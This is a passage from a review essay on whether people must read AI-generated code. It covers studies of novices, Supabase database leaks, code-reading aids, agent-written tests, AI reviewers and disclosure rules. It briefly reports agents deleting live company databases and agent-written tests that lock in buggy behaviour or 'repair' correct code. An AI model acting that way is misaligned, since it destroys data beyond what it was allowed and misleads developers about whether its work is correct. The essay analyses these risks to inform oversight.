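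This worked for crude failures. More than half of the participants at some point got code from Copilot that drew no map at all, and they knew at once that something was wrong. The less experienced ones couldn't say what, so they told Copilot that it hadn't worked, reworded the request or asked it to debug itself, usually without success. (Huang and colleagues cite a study of livestreamed sessions in which one person pasted in 31 error messages in a row.)

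Errors were harder to catch when the map was wrong but plausible. One of the experts, using the editor with the language model, asked for an election map colored by the Democrats' lead. The model colored it by the total number of votes instead, and the expert didn't notice. The program was on the same screen, and it used the column `votes_total` where the expert had asked for `pct_dem_lead`. A person who couldn't program could have spotted that mismatch.

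Whether people can read code also depends on its length. One near-novice was puzzled that all the circles on a map of broadband access were the same size. The editor keeps its programs short, so the participant read the code, saw how it set the sizes, and worked out that most counties must have similar values. With Copilot, the same person got a 403-line file and said, "I'm scared." So some people who are considered unable to read code can read a short program when they have a specific question about it.

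Current agents would prevent many of the blank maps. In July 2026 the researchers gave three of the map tasks to Claude Code, which finished two without help. On the third, it styled one layer wrongly and converted the data for another incorrectly. A researcher caught the errors because they knew the data.

#### Reading a little code

A little training doesn't necessarily help people see what a program does. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), 32 beginning students worked out what result a problem description called for, and then what result a model's code would give. At least once, 29 of them gave the same answer to both when the code did something else, apparently because they assumed it did what the description said. Another student distrusted a function because it called itself, a standard technique that this student didn't use.

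Several scientists who program for their research said in interviews for *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) that they read generated code line by line, while others looked for familiar patterns, such as a loop where they expected one. Logs of their sessions contain several errors that they seem to have missed. One scientist who reported reading line by line had ChatGPT write a program from the methods section of a paper, and appears to have missed an error.

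### Databases that anyone could read

The two best-documented incidents involve the same missing safeguard, row-level security. Many AI-built apps store their data with Supabase, a database service that lets a web page in a visitor's browser access the database directly. Supabase intends the key in the page to be public, so protection comes from row-level security, a set of rules inside the database that determine which rows each visitor may read or change.

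Suppose a page shows users their own profile by requesting only the logged-in user's row from the database. If the database has no rules limiting which rows each person can read, a stranger can copy that request, change it to ask for every row, and get everybody's profile, while the app continues to work normally.

#### Apps built with Lovable

*Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes a flaw that Palmer found on March 20, 2025, in Linkable, a site made with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages. Changing one request exposed the email addresses of about 500 users. Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, then wrote a script to test the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's showcase for the same flaw, and 170 of them (10.3%) had it. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to other services. Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of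 Lovable, but an engineer at Palantir found the same problem independently in April.

Lovable added a security scan that month. According to Palmer, it checked whether a project had any rules, but not whether they were right. In May, Palmer went back to Linkable and found that its rules seemed to apply to logged-in users, but that a request with no login got past them. Palmer added a record marked "paid" to the database without paying.

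Reading the code could have revealed the flaw, but only to someone who knew where to look. The page's code requests the right row, and a reader might well mistake that for the protection. The flaw is in the database, where the access rules are missing or wrong, so someone who reads only the page won't see it. A programmer used to Supabase would probably check those rules first, but a Lovable customer may never have heard of them.

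Palmer gives little evidence about whether anyone had read the code. The claim in the email to Lovable that many users don't fully understand these settings is a hypothesis, and Palmer doesn't report asking the owners of the 170 projects what they had looked at. Linkable is a poor example of a project whose owner couldn't read code, because a Lovable employee maintained it.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. It also records Lovable's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data. If 80% of builders are non-technical, most of those customers have accepted responsibility for protections they can't inspect.

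#### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that became popular in January 2026. Its founder wrote on X, "I didn't write a single line of code". *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers got into the site's database within minutes on January 31. They found the public key in the JavaScript that Moltbook sent to every browser, used it to query the database, and got back the access keys of the site's best-known agents. Moltbook had no row-level security. The database held 1.5 million agent access keys, 35,000 email addresses and about 4,000 private conversations, and anyone could also edit other people's posts. The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the flaw independently.

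As with Lovable, a knowledgeable person who inspected the database setup would have noticed that the rules were missing. But finding every place that needs a rule is harder. Moltbook's maintainer and Wiz knew what they were looking for, and they still needed four rounds of fixes over about three hours, because each round revealed something else that was open.

Moltbook's founder said only that AI wrote the site's code, though people often cite it as a site whose owner never looked at the code. The founder also claimed to have had a vision for the technical architecture, so they may have been able to read the code and may have read some of it. The missing rules show either that nobody who understood them checked them carefully, or that somebody did and let the omission pass.

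In both incidents, a test would have been quicker than reading the code. Sending the database one request without logging in reveals the flaw, and Palmer's script did that for more than a thousand sites in about a day. An owner who can't read code could run such a test if someone told them about it.

### When the agent's action does the damage

Accidents in which an agent deletes a company's live database often appear in the same lists as Moltbook. Inspecting code would not prevent most of them, because the destructive command may never appear in the diff. The relevant check is approving the agent's actions before they run, and giving the agent no access to the live database is better still.

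Some cases are harder to classify. If an agent writes a script that deletes old records and a person runs it the next day, reading the script first could have saved the data. Row-level security is also a borderline case, because an agent may set the rules by sending commands to the database service. If those commands aren't saved in the project's files, someone who reads every file will still miss them.

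### What the cases leave out

Palmer's 10.3% is the closest figure here to a rate, but it measures exposure rather than harm. The only use of the Lovable data that Palmer cites is the Palantir engineer's public demonstration, though criminals would be unlikely to announce theirs. The scan covered only home pages, so it missed anything behind a login. But the figure may also include harmless exposure, because some tables are meant to be public, and Palmer gives examples of private data without counting how many of the 170 projects leaked any.

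The figure also has no baseline. Palmer didn't run the script on Supabase sites that people had written by hand, and experienced programmers leave databases open as well. Wiz likens Moltbook to an earlier leak at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with plenty of programmers. The Stanford logs allow a comparison between agents' code and people's, but the people were building different things from the agents.

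A failure is reported only if somebody notices it. Wiz looked at Moltbook because it was famous, and Palmer looked at Lovable's showcase because it was a convenient list. A small shop's booking system with the same flaw may leak data for years. Mistakes in analysis are even less likely to surface, because nothing crashes and no outsider looks for them. A sales manager might choose a price using an analysis that tested only one, or an airport might plan its bird control around totals that count blanks as zero.

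## Trials of ways to improve or replace reading

Few teams can give people several times as many hours to read code, and teaching every Lovable customer about database rules is impractical. Researchers and companies have therefore tried to make code easier to read or to replace reading with another check. The most useful trials count the faults left in the code at the end. Several others measure only how well people understood the code or how they felt about the tool.

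### Tools that help people read

A language model writes code one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. An ordinary assistant shows only the finished suggestion, but HiLDe, an experimental assistant, also shows some of the options the model didn't choose. For example, if the model writes a line that scrambles a user's password with a fast method called SHA-256, HiLDe highlights the method's name, and the programmer can open a list of alternatives with a short explanation of each. One is scrypt, which needs a lot of memory, so an attacker who steals the database needs far longer to guess the passwords. If the programmer picks scrypt, the model rewrites the rest of the suggestion to match.

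The probabilities alone are a poor guide to what to highlight, because they may be spread evenly over possible names for a variable, where the choice hardly matters, and concentrated on a popular but insecure function. In *HILDE*, Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025) used a second model to rate how much each alternative would change the program's behavior, and highlighted only a handful of choices.

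They tested it on 18 people, 16 of them students. Each did two short tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant, which ran on the same model and could show up to five complete alternatives. Nobody told the participants to concentrate on security, only to submit code they would be comfortable adding to a public project. Their code contained 2.67 vulnerabilities on average with HiLDe and 3.89 with the ordinary assistant (p = 0.01). They also took about twice as long to accept a suggestion, 76 seconds against 36. (The paper says that people trusted AI code more with HiLDe, but the averages it gives, 3.39 with HiLDe and 3.72 without, point the other way.)

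The researchers counted the faults, so this is good evidence that an aid can reduce them. It is less clear how far the result extends, because they had tuned HiLDe's prompt slightly towards security and chosen tasks where the model was likely to write vulnerable code. The highlights therefore probably fell on the flaws they later counted.

One task was a version of Perry's directory task. HiLDe often led people to a function that resolves the two dots in a path, which blocked `/safedir/../etc/passwd`. But no HiLDe user chose the function that also resolves symbolic links, and this was the only flaw they left in more often than people using the ordinary assistant. One person fixed both problems, using the ordinary assistant and the documentation. Listing a model's alternatives can help programmers choose among them, but those who stop at the first improvement may think the problem is solved.

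#### Maps of a project

HiLDe suits suggestions of a few lines. An agent's change may cover a dozen files, which is too much to review choice by choice, so two newer tools draw a map of the project instead.

Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe-GUIDE*, put a diagram beside the agent's chat window. Boxes stand for the things the program does, arrows show how they depend on each other, and the boxes the agent has just changed stay highlighted until the next request. The researchers randomly assigned eight of 16 developers to use the chat with the diagram and the other eight to use the chat alone. Each developer had the agent make three changes to an existing program, each building on the last, and then answered questions about the result.

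Participants' median score on the features they had just had the agent build was 6.0 out of 16 with the diagram and 5.5 without it. Those with the diagram earned more of their points on how parts of the program connect and fewer on where to find something in the code, which fits what the diagram shows. With eight people in each group, these differences could easily be chance. Chou and colleagues did not measure whether the diagram helped anyone find a fault.

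The low scores in both groups matter more than the difference between them. Participants got little more than a third of the points, even though they could look through the project during the test. People in both groups described pasting the task straight into the chat, and all eight users of the diagram admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. They didn't need to look at the diagram, which limited how much it could help.

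Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rasoi*, gave 12 developers a tool that draws a new map after each change by the agent and colors whatever the agent has added, modified or removed. The developers used it on their own projects for a week. Ten of the 12 said it made them more confident in their own understanding of the code, and two said it made them trust the agent more.

Two of the developers describe using the map to catch a fault. One had asked for an Android service to be made more robust, saw a "-1" on the map, and found that the agent had removed a sound that warned users. Another had asked an agent to split a program into modules, saw that the map hadn't changed, and then found that the program was broken. These are anecdotes with no comparison group, and an ordinary diff might have revealed both problems. The coding agent also writes the maps, following instructions that the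 developer copies into its settings. If the agent is wrong about what it changed, its map may well contain the same mistake.

### What a passing test establishes

In the HiLDe experiment, 70 of the 72 attempts passed the tests that came with the tasks, and in the Vibe-GUIDE experiment all 48 did. The tests showed that the programs basically worked, but not which ones stored passwords insecurely.

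A passing test shows only that the program gives the expected results on the inputs someone chose. Perry's flawed directory function passes the obvious tests but fails one that asks for `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, and whoever thinks of that test already knows about the flaw. Tests are excellent at stopping a known fault from coming back, but much weaker at catching one that nobody has thought of.

Agents now write many of these tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a test file for 83.6% of a set of real software problems. The tests are decent by the usual measures. One is the mutation score, the share of small deliberate changes to a program, such as turning "less than" into "less than or equal to", that the tests catch. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), tests by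 Claude averaged 0.752, Cursor 0.647, people 0.566 and Codex 0.546. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), which covers more than 200,000 files, reports that agents' tests are far more likely than people's to cover awkward inputs such as zero or no value at all, but their results are also more likely to vary from one run to the next.

But the mutation score is calculated as if the existing program were correct. Suppose an agent has written the bird-strike program so that a blank cost counts as zero, and then writes a test with three made-up reports, one with a blank cost, which expects the blank to add nothing. Any altered program that gave blanks another value would fail, so the test scores well, but it also builds in an assumption that somebody ought to question. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which models' tests frequently recorded what a program does instead of what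 it should do, "turning bugs into passing tests". If the agent later relies on a wrong expectation, it may also "repair" code that was right.

When one agent writes both the code and the tests, a passing test still rules out slips such as a misspelled column name, but not a misunderstanding of the request.

*The Kitchen Loop* (2026) makes the best case for replacing reading with tests. It proposes tests so strict that nobody needs to audit the code that passes them, and it excludes tests written by the same agent as the code. The tests have to run the whole system and compare the outcome with facts that the code's author can't fake. For a payment program, such a fact might be the balance that the bank reports afterwards. Such a fact is harder to find for the bird-strike program, which the user is running because nobody knows the totals.

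### AI reviewers

A second model can read every line of a change, however long, and some organizations already let agents review their own code. Estimates of how well this works depend heavily on what researchers count.

#### Merges and resolved comments

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) collected 3,109 agent-written pull requests on GitHub that had review comments. Their main comparison covers about half of these. It excludes pull requests where both people and AI tools commented, or where a reviewer formally approved or asked for changes. People merged 127 of the 281 pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed (45%) and 804 of the 1,176 that only people had reviewed (68%).

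As Chowdhury and colleagues themselves caution, the correlation doesn't establish that AI review makes a change less likely to succeed. Many AI reviewers comment automatically on every change, while maintainers tend to comment on changes that seem worth the trouble, so proposals that interested nobody collect in the AI-only group. Also, 20% of the AI-only group were still open, against 10% of the others. Excluding open proposals shrinks the gap from 23 points to about 20 (56% against 76%).

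The merge rate is also an odd measure of a reviewer, since one who finds a serious flaw ought to lower it.

Chowdhury and colleagues blame the abandoned changes partly on noisy comments. They searched the comments on the 98 AI-only pull requests that people had closed without merging for words about matters such as crashes, security and performance. In 60% of these pull requests, no more than 30% of the comments contained such words. But they didn't run the same search on the merged pull requests, whose comments may have been just as noisy. The most frequent reviewer, on 36 of the 98, was GitHub's own security scanner, which most people wouldn't call an AI reviewer.

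Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, tracked 54,713 comments that Copilot, Cursor and Codex left on pull requests in 341 Python projects. Developers marked 73% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67% of Cursor's and 55% of Codex's. These rates look high compared with those of Zhong and colleagues, who found that people adopted 16.6% of the code that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of the code that human reviewers suggested.

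Both can be right. A comment counts as resolved when someone on the project presses a button, which they may do after fixing the problem in their own way, or just to clear the page. Zhong and colleagues counted suggested code that ended up in the project. (When people did adopt an AI reviewer's code, it tended to make the program longer and more complex than a human reviewer's would have.)

Developers left 15,652 comments unresolved and replied to only 1,056 of them. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of these discussions. In 114, the developer had accepted the advice but left the comment unresolved. In 112, the developer said the code was intentional, and in 67, that the comment was wrong. The most active fifth of each project's contributors wrote 81 of the 112 explanations. People who know a project well can explain why the code is written as it is, while a newcomer may simply make the suggested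 change.

#### Known bugs

Merges and resolved comments don't show whether an AI reviewer finds the faults that matter. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 old pull requests that had each introduced a known bug. Three judging models rated an average of 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but it found the known bug in only 8.1% of the pull requests. A developer who saw only its comments could easily have overrated it. The best reviewers, which ran on models from before mid-2026, found about a third of the bugs.

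A larger test with newer models gives much better results. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected bugs that people had confirmed in 98 open-source projects and traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. They had agents review 1,000 of these pull requests without telling the agents that there was a bug. In half of the tasks, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the merge, and in the other half the bug was merged and reported later. An agent got credit if the bug was among its first five comments.

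| Reviewer | Bugs that people caught in review | Bugs that people missed in review |
|---|---|---|
| The human reviewers | 100% (by design) | 0% (by design) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |

Claude Opus 5 found almost two-thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, at an average cost of about $3 per review. It caught 71.9% of the bugs over both halves, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 about five months earlier.

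Yang and colleagues add that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1%. This figure is the half that people caught plus 64.2% of the other half, so it holds only if people keep reading as carefully as before. The 29 developers who started from an automated review read less carefully, because they concentrated on the places it had flagged.

The test is also limited to bugs that somebody eventually found. It doesn't count false alarms, and Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per review, each of which a person would have to consider. Results were up to 25.5% worse on code from a large company, where only 23% of the bugs were visible in the diff itself, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Agents also did worse on larger changes, which people have the least time for.

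A reader who doesn't know what a program is for can't find some of its faults. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments, each with five functions and one planted bug per function. AI reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of the bugs, depending on how obscure the subject was. One function estimated a rate between two known values by the wrong method. In all five reviews, the model objected to something else and declared the function correct. Nothing in the code showed which method the author should have used.

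AI review hasn't clearly reduced people's workload either. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, respondents who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up with pull requests than those who didn't. The users may have adopted it because they were already behind.

### Machine-checked proof

In formal verification, somebody writes a precise statement about what a program does, then proves it in a form that a computer can check step by step. The proof can cover every possible input, which tests usually can't. People don't need to read the proof, even if a model wrote it, because the checker rejects it if any step fails.

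A proof covers only the statement it proves. An automatic audit proved that the steel mill program would never press a slab too thin, but not that it would finish its jobs, and the program failed to finish 5 of 42 in simulation. A statement may also cover only inputs up to a certain size. The student's shopping-list function wrote an item's name into memory without checking its length, so a model could prove it safe for short names even though it is unsafe for names that don't fit.

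A person therefore still has to read the statement being proved. For the directory function, someone might ask for a proof that every path the function opens begins with `/safedir`. The flawed function has this property, so a model could prove it and the checker would accept the proof. The user instead needs a proof that every *file* the function opens is inside the directory. The two statements sound almost alike, and someone who would overlook the flaw in the code could overlook it in the first statement too.

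People also need to read the assumptions, because a proof about files relies on a description of how the operating system finds them. If that description leaves out symbolic links, a model could prove the second statement for a function that resolves only the dots, which is the version HiLDe's users tended to choose. The proof would be correct, but on a real computer the function would still let an attacker out of the directory.

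Reading a statement of a few lines takes much less work than reading a program of several thousand, so proof could make inspection practical where it no longer is. Proof works best for properties that are easy to state and apply to many programs, such as the absence of memory errors. It would help less with the bird-strike program, because a model could prove that the program adds up every cost in the table correctly and the user would still not know what the airports meant by a blank.

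### Rules about disclosure and sign-off

Many open-source projects have responded with rules for contributors instead of new tools. Robles (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, finds that the rules are meant, among other things, to protect maintainers' scarce attention, keep someone accountable for each change, and preserve a way for newcomers to learn.

About half of the policies require contributors to disclose their use of AI. The share is 48.8% in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), which covers popular projects, and 51% in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026). In the second study, 74% of policies explicitly require a person to be involved. The Python project appreciates disclosure but doesn't require it. The Linux kernel recently stopped asking contributors to name the model, to "avoid free advertising to proprietary software companies". Other projects ask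 for disclosure only if AI wrote a "significant" part of the code or if the contributor used it "meaningfully", and leave contributors to decide what those words mean.

These studies describe the rules' contents. To measure the rules' effects, researchers would have to compare contributions before and after a project adopted them, preferably alongside similar projects that did not, and nobody seems to have done this. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' changes merged without human review fell from more than half to about 12% within a year. New rules may have contributed to that, but the data don't show whether they did.

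The indirect evidence on disclosure rules is not very encouraging. Such rules depend on honesty because reviewers often can't tell when a model wrote the code. Most of Tang's participants who weren't told didn't realize it. Experiments with labels suggest that people who do know look at the code for longer but don't necessarily decide differently.

A rule that a person must approve every change is easier to enforce, but a person can click approve without reading the change. At the company that set out to double its output, people kept approving about half of all pull requests without commenting while the number of pull requests tripled. The company policies that Khojah's participants described asked for extra care with AI code but didn't explain what that meant.

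The rules may improve accountability more than inspection. Before reviewing an AI pull request, Rahman's respondents wanted to know that somebody would answer questions about it and maintain the code. A rule that assigns this responsibility lets a maintainer close a pull request when its author can't explain it, which takes less time than finding its faults.

### Whether a person has to read the code

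Addy Osmani, a software engineer who discloses that he helps build a tool that writes code, used to advise people to review every line a model generates. In *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026), he instead says that every change needs some form of review and a person who "owns the decision" to ship it, but that this person need not read every line. He argues that how soon a team can stop reading should depend on how hard it is to check code that nobody has read and to undo a failure that the checks miss.

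Osmani's best argument is that careful reading was never as good a safeguard as people remember. Anthropic estimated that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai site before they reached users. The existing process had missed all of those bugs, though the estimate also implies that the automated review would have missed the other two-thirds. Osmani adds that a typical Anthropic engineer was merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that nobody reads eight times as much code carefully. If people can't read everything, it is better to choose what deserves a close look than to skim all of it.

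In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) describes reading no code. Martin writes down what the program should do for its users, has agents build it, has different models review it, and then tries it out by hand. For a service that reports football scores, that means checking that the scores match the games, that replies come quickly, and that no passwords appear in the logs. The strength of this approach is that Martin judges the program against requirements written before the code, which the agents cannot change. A reviewer who reads a diff tends to follow the author's reasoning.

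Martin says it "isn't safe" to stop reading code, and ships when there is no known problem left to fix. This approach can miss a flaw if nobody thought to write the requirement it violates. Someone trying out an app with Linkable's flaw as an ordinary user would have seen their own profile, as intended, and had no reason to ask whether a stranger could see it too.

Critics reply that a person can't own a decision they don't understand, and Chou and colleagues explain why. In 1985 the computer scientist Peter Naur described a programmer's knowledge as a theory of the program, which people build by working on it. If an agent does the work, people accept changes without building the theory, and their understanding falls further behind with every change. The researcher Margaret-Anne Storey calls this cognitive debt. An owner in this position can be blamed for a change but can't tell whether the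 tests cover the risky part, whether the AI reviewer's objection is a false alarm, or what else will break if they undo the change.

Some evidence supports the critics. For example, scores were about a third in Chou's experiment, and half of Wu's respondents sometimes approve code they don't fully understand. This shows that people who delegate often fail to understand the code, but not that reading every line is the only way to understand it, or even a reliable way.

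In *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, Bakker (2026) argues that developers who submit a change must understand what it does, its risks, and how it affects other code, but not each line. They should then ask colleagues about particular decisions, such as whether a setting's new default could cause problems. A question like that shows a colleague where to look more clearly than a 400-line diff does. If nothing needs discussion, and the team has good checks and trusts its members, Bakker would merge without further review.

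Bakker's rule is harder to meet than it seems. Few of Chou's participants could have met it for the features they had just finished, so a team that adopted it would have to check whether its developers understand their changes. It could do this through the audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, in which an outsider asks staff to explain their work.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about Osmani's second cost, which varies widely between programs. If a web page sorts a list wrongly, someone complains and an agent fixes it within the hour. Moltbook's maintainer closed the database within hours of the warning, but could not have taken back a private message that a stranger had already copied. The mistake in the bird-strike totals would take one line to correct, but someone would first have to notice it, and nobody has a reason to check figures that look plausible.
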